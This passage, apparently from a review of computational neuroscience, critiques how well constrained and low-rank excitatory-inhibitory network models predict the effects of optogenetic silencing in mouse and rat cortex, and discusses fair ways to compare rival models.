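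An advantage of 5 points is modest, and it is unclear whether either model beats a baseline that predicts no change. That baseline's error is the average size of the measured changes, which Sourmpis and colleagues do not report. If, for example, light lowered the hit rate by 40 points in 6 of the 18 combinations and by 5 points in the other 12, the baseline's error would be 16.7 points, about the same as the constrained network's. Neither published review asked for the true figure, but researchers could calculate it from the public dataset.

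Measurement noise accounts for part of the error. Esmaeili and colleagues used light on a third of the trials, divided among four periods. Half of all trials had a whisker touch. If the periods were equally common, one trial in 24 combined a touch with light in a given period. A mouse that completed 240 trials for one area would have about 10 such trials, and nine mice would have about 90. At a hit rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 5 points, so even a perfect model's predictions would differ from the measured hit rates by about 4 points on average.

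The constrained network accurately predicted the effects of silencing the primary whisker sensory cortex, the anterior lateral motor cortex and the tongue and jaw motor cortex, but it underestimated the effects of silencing the secondary whisker sensory cortex and both whisker motor areas. Esmaeili and colleagues found that, around the time of the touch, silencing the secondary whisker sensory cortex had a stronger effect than silencing any other area. They propose that the signal travels from the primary to the secondary sensory cortex, then through the secondary whisker motor cortex to the anterior lateral motor cortex. The model therefore underestimated the importance of both intermediate areas in this proposed pathway.

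One possible reason is that the model sends the whisker signal directly to every unit in all six areas. The anterior lateral motor cortex can then receive the signal without the intermediate areas, so silencing them has less effect. If so, better rules for the connections between areas would not fix the error. The researchers would have to restrict which units receive the input.

The simulated light also differed slightly from the real light. In the mice, the period around the touch ended 200 milliseconds after the touch, but in the model it ended after 100 milliseconds. Sourmpis and colleagues also tuned the light power to their own model, and they describe no separate search for the generic network. Some of the 5-point advantage could come from this tuning.

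A referee asked why the paper did not report correlations or R². Sourmpis and colleagues replied that the experimenters had recorded neurons and perturbed activity with light in separate sessions, so there were no recordings of perturbed activity to compare with the models. They could test only whether the models predicted licking. A model could predict licking correctly while getting the neural response wrong, because many patterns of activity lead to the same choice. In the simulated circuits, they could have calculated an effect score for each neuron.

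### Choosing between rival models

Researchers need to apply the perturbation to every model by the same rule. If they tune the strength of the light for one model, they should tune it for the others too. Otherwise, a model may do better in the comparison because of the tuning.

Researchers also need to decide what the result should generalise to. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted three to six networks of each type from different random starts and used the variation between them in their significance tests. These tests show whether new fits of the same models would rank the same way on the same 18 inactivations. To find out whether the ranking would hold for other inactivations, researchers could calculate the difference in error between the models for each inactivation and resample the inactivations. If these differences had a standard deviation of 15 points, their average over 18 inactivations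 would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and an advantage of 5 points would be inconclusive.

Choosing the best-scoring of several models tends to make it look better than it is. If seven models are equally good and each measured error has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best-scoring one will appear about 2.7 points better than the average by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the model on one set of perturbations and reporting its score on another.

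Another referee suggested that including perturbed trials in the fit might make some of the constraints unnecessary. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably improve the predictions, but they had too few perturbed trials for both fitting and testing. They also wanted to know whether the constraints helped with perturbations the model had never been fitted to, which requires fitting it only to unperturbed trials.

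The models themselves can help researchers choose an informative perturbation. Let Y be the total movement of the jaw and u_i(t) the input to unit i at time t. For a small added input Δu, Sourmpis and colleagues use the approximation

$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i,t}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial u_i(t)}\,\Delta u_i(t)$$

Backpropagation gives the derivatives for all units at once. In a simulated test, stimulating the 20 units with the largest derivatives made the jaw move more, and stimulating the 20 with the most negative derivatives made it move less. The test used another network fitted to the mouse data in place of a real mouse, so the method still needs testing in an animal.

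The same derivatives could help distinguish rival models. If one model gives three units derivatives of (3, 1, −1) and another gives (3, −1, 1), the models predict opposite changes from stimulating the second unit, so that test can distinguish them. Stimulating the first unit has the largest effect, but both models predict the same change. In low-rank surrogates, this method would tend to select units whose n entries differ between the models.

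### Low rank with cell types

Sourmpis and colleagues did not test whether low-rank connectivity could also improve predictions for perturbed trials, though they do not rule it out. There is no strong reason to expect low rank alone to help with this kind of perturbation, because it does not determine which units excite and which inhibit. However, researchers can combine it with constraints on cell types, as O'Shea and colleagues did for low-dimensional dynamics in their excitatory-inhibitory model of monkey cortex.

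*Disentangling the Roles of Distinct Cell Classes with Cell-Type Dynamical Systems* (Jha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for linear models, a latent linear dynamical system with separate hidden variables for excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Excitatory variables can only raise the other variables, and inhibitory ones can only lower them. Each neuron's activity is a non-negative combination of the variables for its own type.

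Without noise, this model is equivalent to a linear low-rank network that obeys Dale's law, as long as the network's connectivity can be written in the form

$$J = UV^{\top}$$

Each column of U is an m vector with non-negative entries that covers only one cell type. Each column of V is an n vector whose entries are non-negative for excitatory units and zero or negative for inhibitory ones. With two excitatory units and one inhibitory unit, an example is

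$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1&-0.4\\0.2&0.2&-0.1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1&-0.4\\0.6&0.2&-0.8\\0.2&0.2&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first two columns contain the outgoing connections of the excitatory units and are positive. The third belongs to the inhibitory unit and is negative. The hidden variables follow x_{t+1} = VᵀU x_t, and here

$$V^{\top}U=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.4\\0.6&-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

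so the small system has the same arrangement of signs as the full network. With noise, the equivalence requires further conditions. In simulations of networks of this form, Jha and colleagues recovered the connectivity more accurately than with an ordinary latent linear system fitted to the same amount of data.

They then fitted the model to 353 trials from one rat that heard clicks on its left and right and had to choose the side with more clicks. The recording covered 109 neurons in the frontal orienting fields, a cortical area, and the anterior dorsal striatum, a deeper structure. The model had six hidden variables for each cell type in each region, which made 18 because they treated all the recorded striatal neurons as inhibitory. It predicted held-out ordinary trials better than the ordinary linear system did, so the ranking did not reverse, whereas it had for Sourmpis and colleagues.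 A constraint can improve both scores if it is roughly correct and too few data are available to infer it from the data alone.

Earlier experiments had shown that silencing the cortical area biased rats' choices only if it was done in the second half of a trial, whereas silencing the striatum in either half biased them. Jha and colleagues imitated this by holding the hidden variables of the targeted cells at a negative value, and read out the choice with a classifier fitted to ordinary trials. Their model reproduced the pattern, although it had not been fitted to any perturbed trials. After early silencing, the cortical variables recovered, apparently with help from the striatum. The ordinary linear system predicted only a small bias from silencing the striatum.

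This is encouraging, but the test had only four outcomes, and the model had to predict only which of them would involve a strong bias. Jha and colleagues used a parameter search to choose the silencing strength and did not match the size of the effects.

The comparison with the ordinary linear system was also uneven. That system had 12 hidden variables instead of 18, and Jha and colleagues silenced a region by holding three of the region's six variables at a negative value. The sign of a hidden variable in such a system is arbitrary, because reversing it along with all its weights leaves the model's activity unchanged. A negative value can therefore mean more firing in some neurons and less in others, so the ordinary system may have failed because it received a different perturbation. It would be fairer to convert both models into networks and silence the same neurons in each.

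A theoretical result also suggests that the signs of connection weights can affect stability in low-rank networks. *Approximating nonlinear functions with latent boundaries in low-rank excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (2023) studies spiking networks whose activity stays near a boundary in a space of inputs and outputs. Networks that break Dale's law can also form a boundary, but it is only locally stable, and certain perturbations can make the activity grow explosively. A surrogate that breaks Dale's law could therefore behave well on ordinary trials and fail after a large enough perturbation.

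Adding cell types and areas raises the rank only slightly. With at least one hidden variable for each cell type in each area, a surrogate of the six areas in the mouse study would need a rank of about 12, compared with 1,500 units. Local inhibition is easy to include. For each m vector that covers one area, the researcher sets to zero the n entries of inhibitory units in the other areas.

A detailed wiring map is harder to combine with low rank. If three units all connect to one another and to themselves with weight 1, the connectivity matrix has rank one. Removing the self-connections raises the rank to three. Imposing an exact map of thousands of present and absent connections would usually raise the rank too, on a larger scale. Researchers could instead use the map to set average connection strengths between cell types, or penalise connections that are absent from the map. Measured wiring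 can help models that are not low-rank, as it did for Lueckmann and colleagues in their simulated zebrafish. Sourmpis and colleagues also cite models of fly vision that improved when researchers added detailed cell types and wiring.
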